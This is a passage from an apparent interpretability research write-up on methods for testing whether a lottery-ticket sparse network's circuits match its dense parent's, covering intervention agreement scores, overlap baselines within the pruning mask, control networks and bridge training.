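where y_D and y_T are the dense network's and the ticket's answers. This share should cover only pairs for which the change alters the dense network's answer, and a second calculation should cover those for which it alters the ticket's. Otherwise the score can be misleading. If the networks normally agree and the change affects each of them on 10% of pairs, they will still agree on at least 80%, even if it never affects both on the same pair. A test of the whole circuit would repeat this for each node and also cut the matching connections, because networks can share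 a variable but compute it differently.

Searching the dense network repeatedly would show how much its own circuits overlap with one another. That overlap is the baseline for judging how much they overlap with the ticket's circuits. Reporting only the best-matching pair would exaggerate the similarity, as in the example with 85 circuits.

Researchers need to compare other networks to explain why a sparse network's circuits match a dense network's. These networks should reach similar accuracy where possible, and researchers should align their units with the dense network's before comparing edges.

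| Comparison with the dense network | What a similarly good match would suggest |
|---|---|
| Second dense network with a new seed | training usually leads to this circuit |
| Random sparse network | the circuit does not depend on the pruning mask |
| Reinitialised ticket | the mask may be enough, without the original weights |
| Ticket before retraining | the circuit was already present |
| Untrained dense network | the search can find such a circuit almost anywhere |

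A good match in the second dense network would mean that the ticket had learned a common solution rather than one peculiar to its parent. The ticket could still have the same features as its parent.

The inherited mask can by itself create overlap between the ticket's circuit and the dense network's, as in the four-feature example. Suppose a layer has 1,000 weights, the dense network's circuit uses nine of them, and pruning keeps 100, including those nine. If the ticket's circuit used nine of the remaining 100 at random, the two circuits would share 0.81 weights on average. If it drew its nine from all 1,000, the average would be 0.081. The correct baseline for a ticket's edges is therefore other circuits within the same mask, not circuits drawn from the whole dense network.

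For sparse models trained on their own, the corresponding danger is that training the bridge makes the sparse model imitate the dense one. Researchers could avoid this by training the sparse model first, freezing both models, and only then training the bridge. The bridge could still learn from the data what the sparse model hasn't, so they should fit it on ordinary text and test it on unseen interventions, with an untrained sparse model as a control. If changing the sparse model's quote-type neuron still changed the dense model's choice of quotation mark, the sparse model would have learned a variable the dense model uses without being trained to imitate it. Showing that the rest of the circuit matches would require the same test on the quote detector and on the attention head that connects the two.
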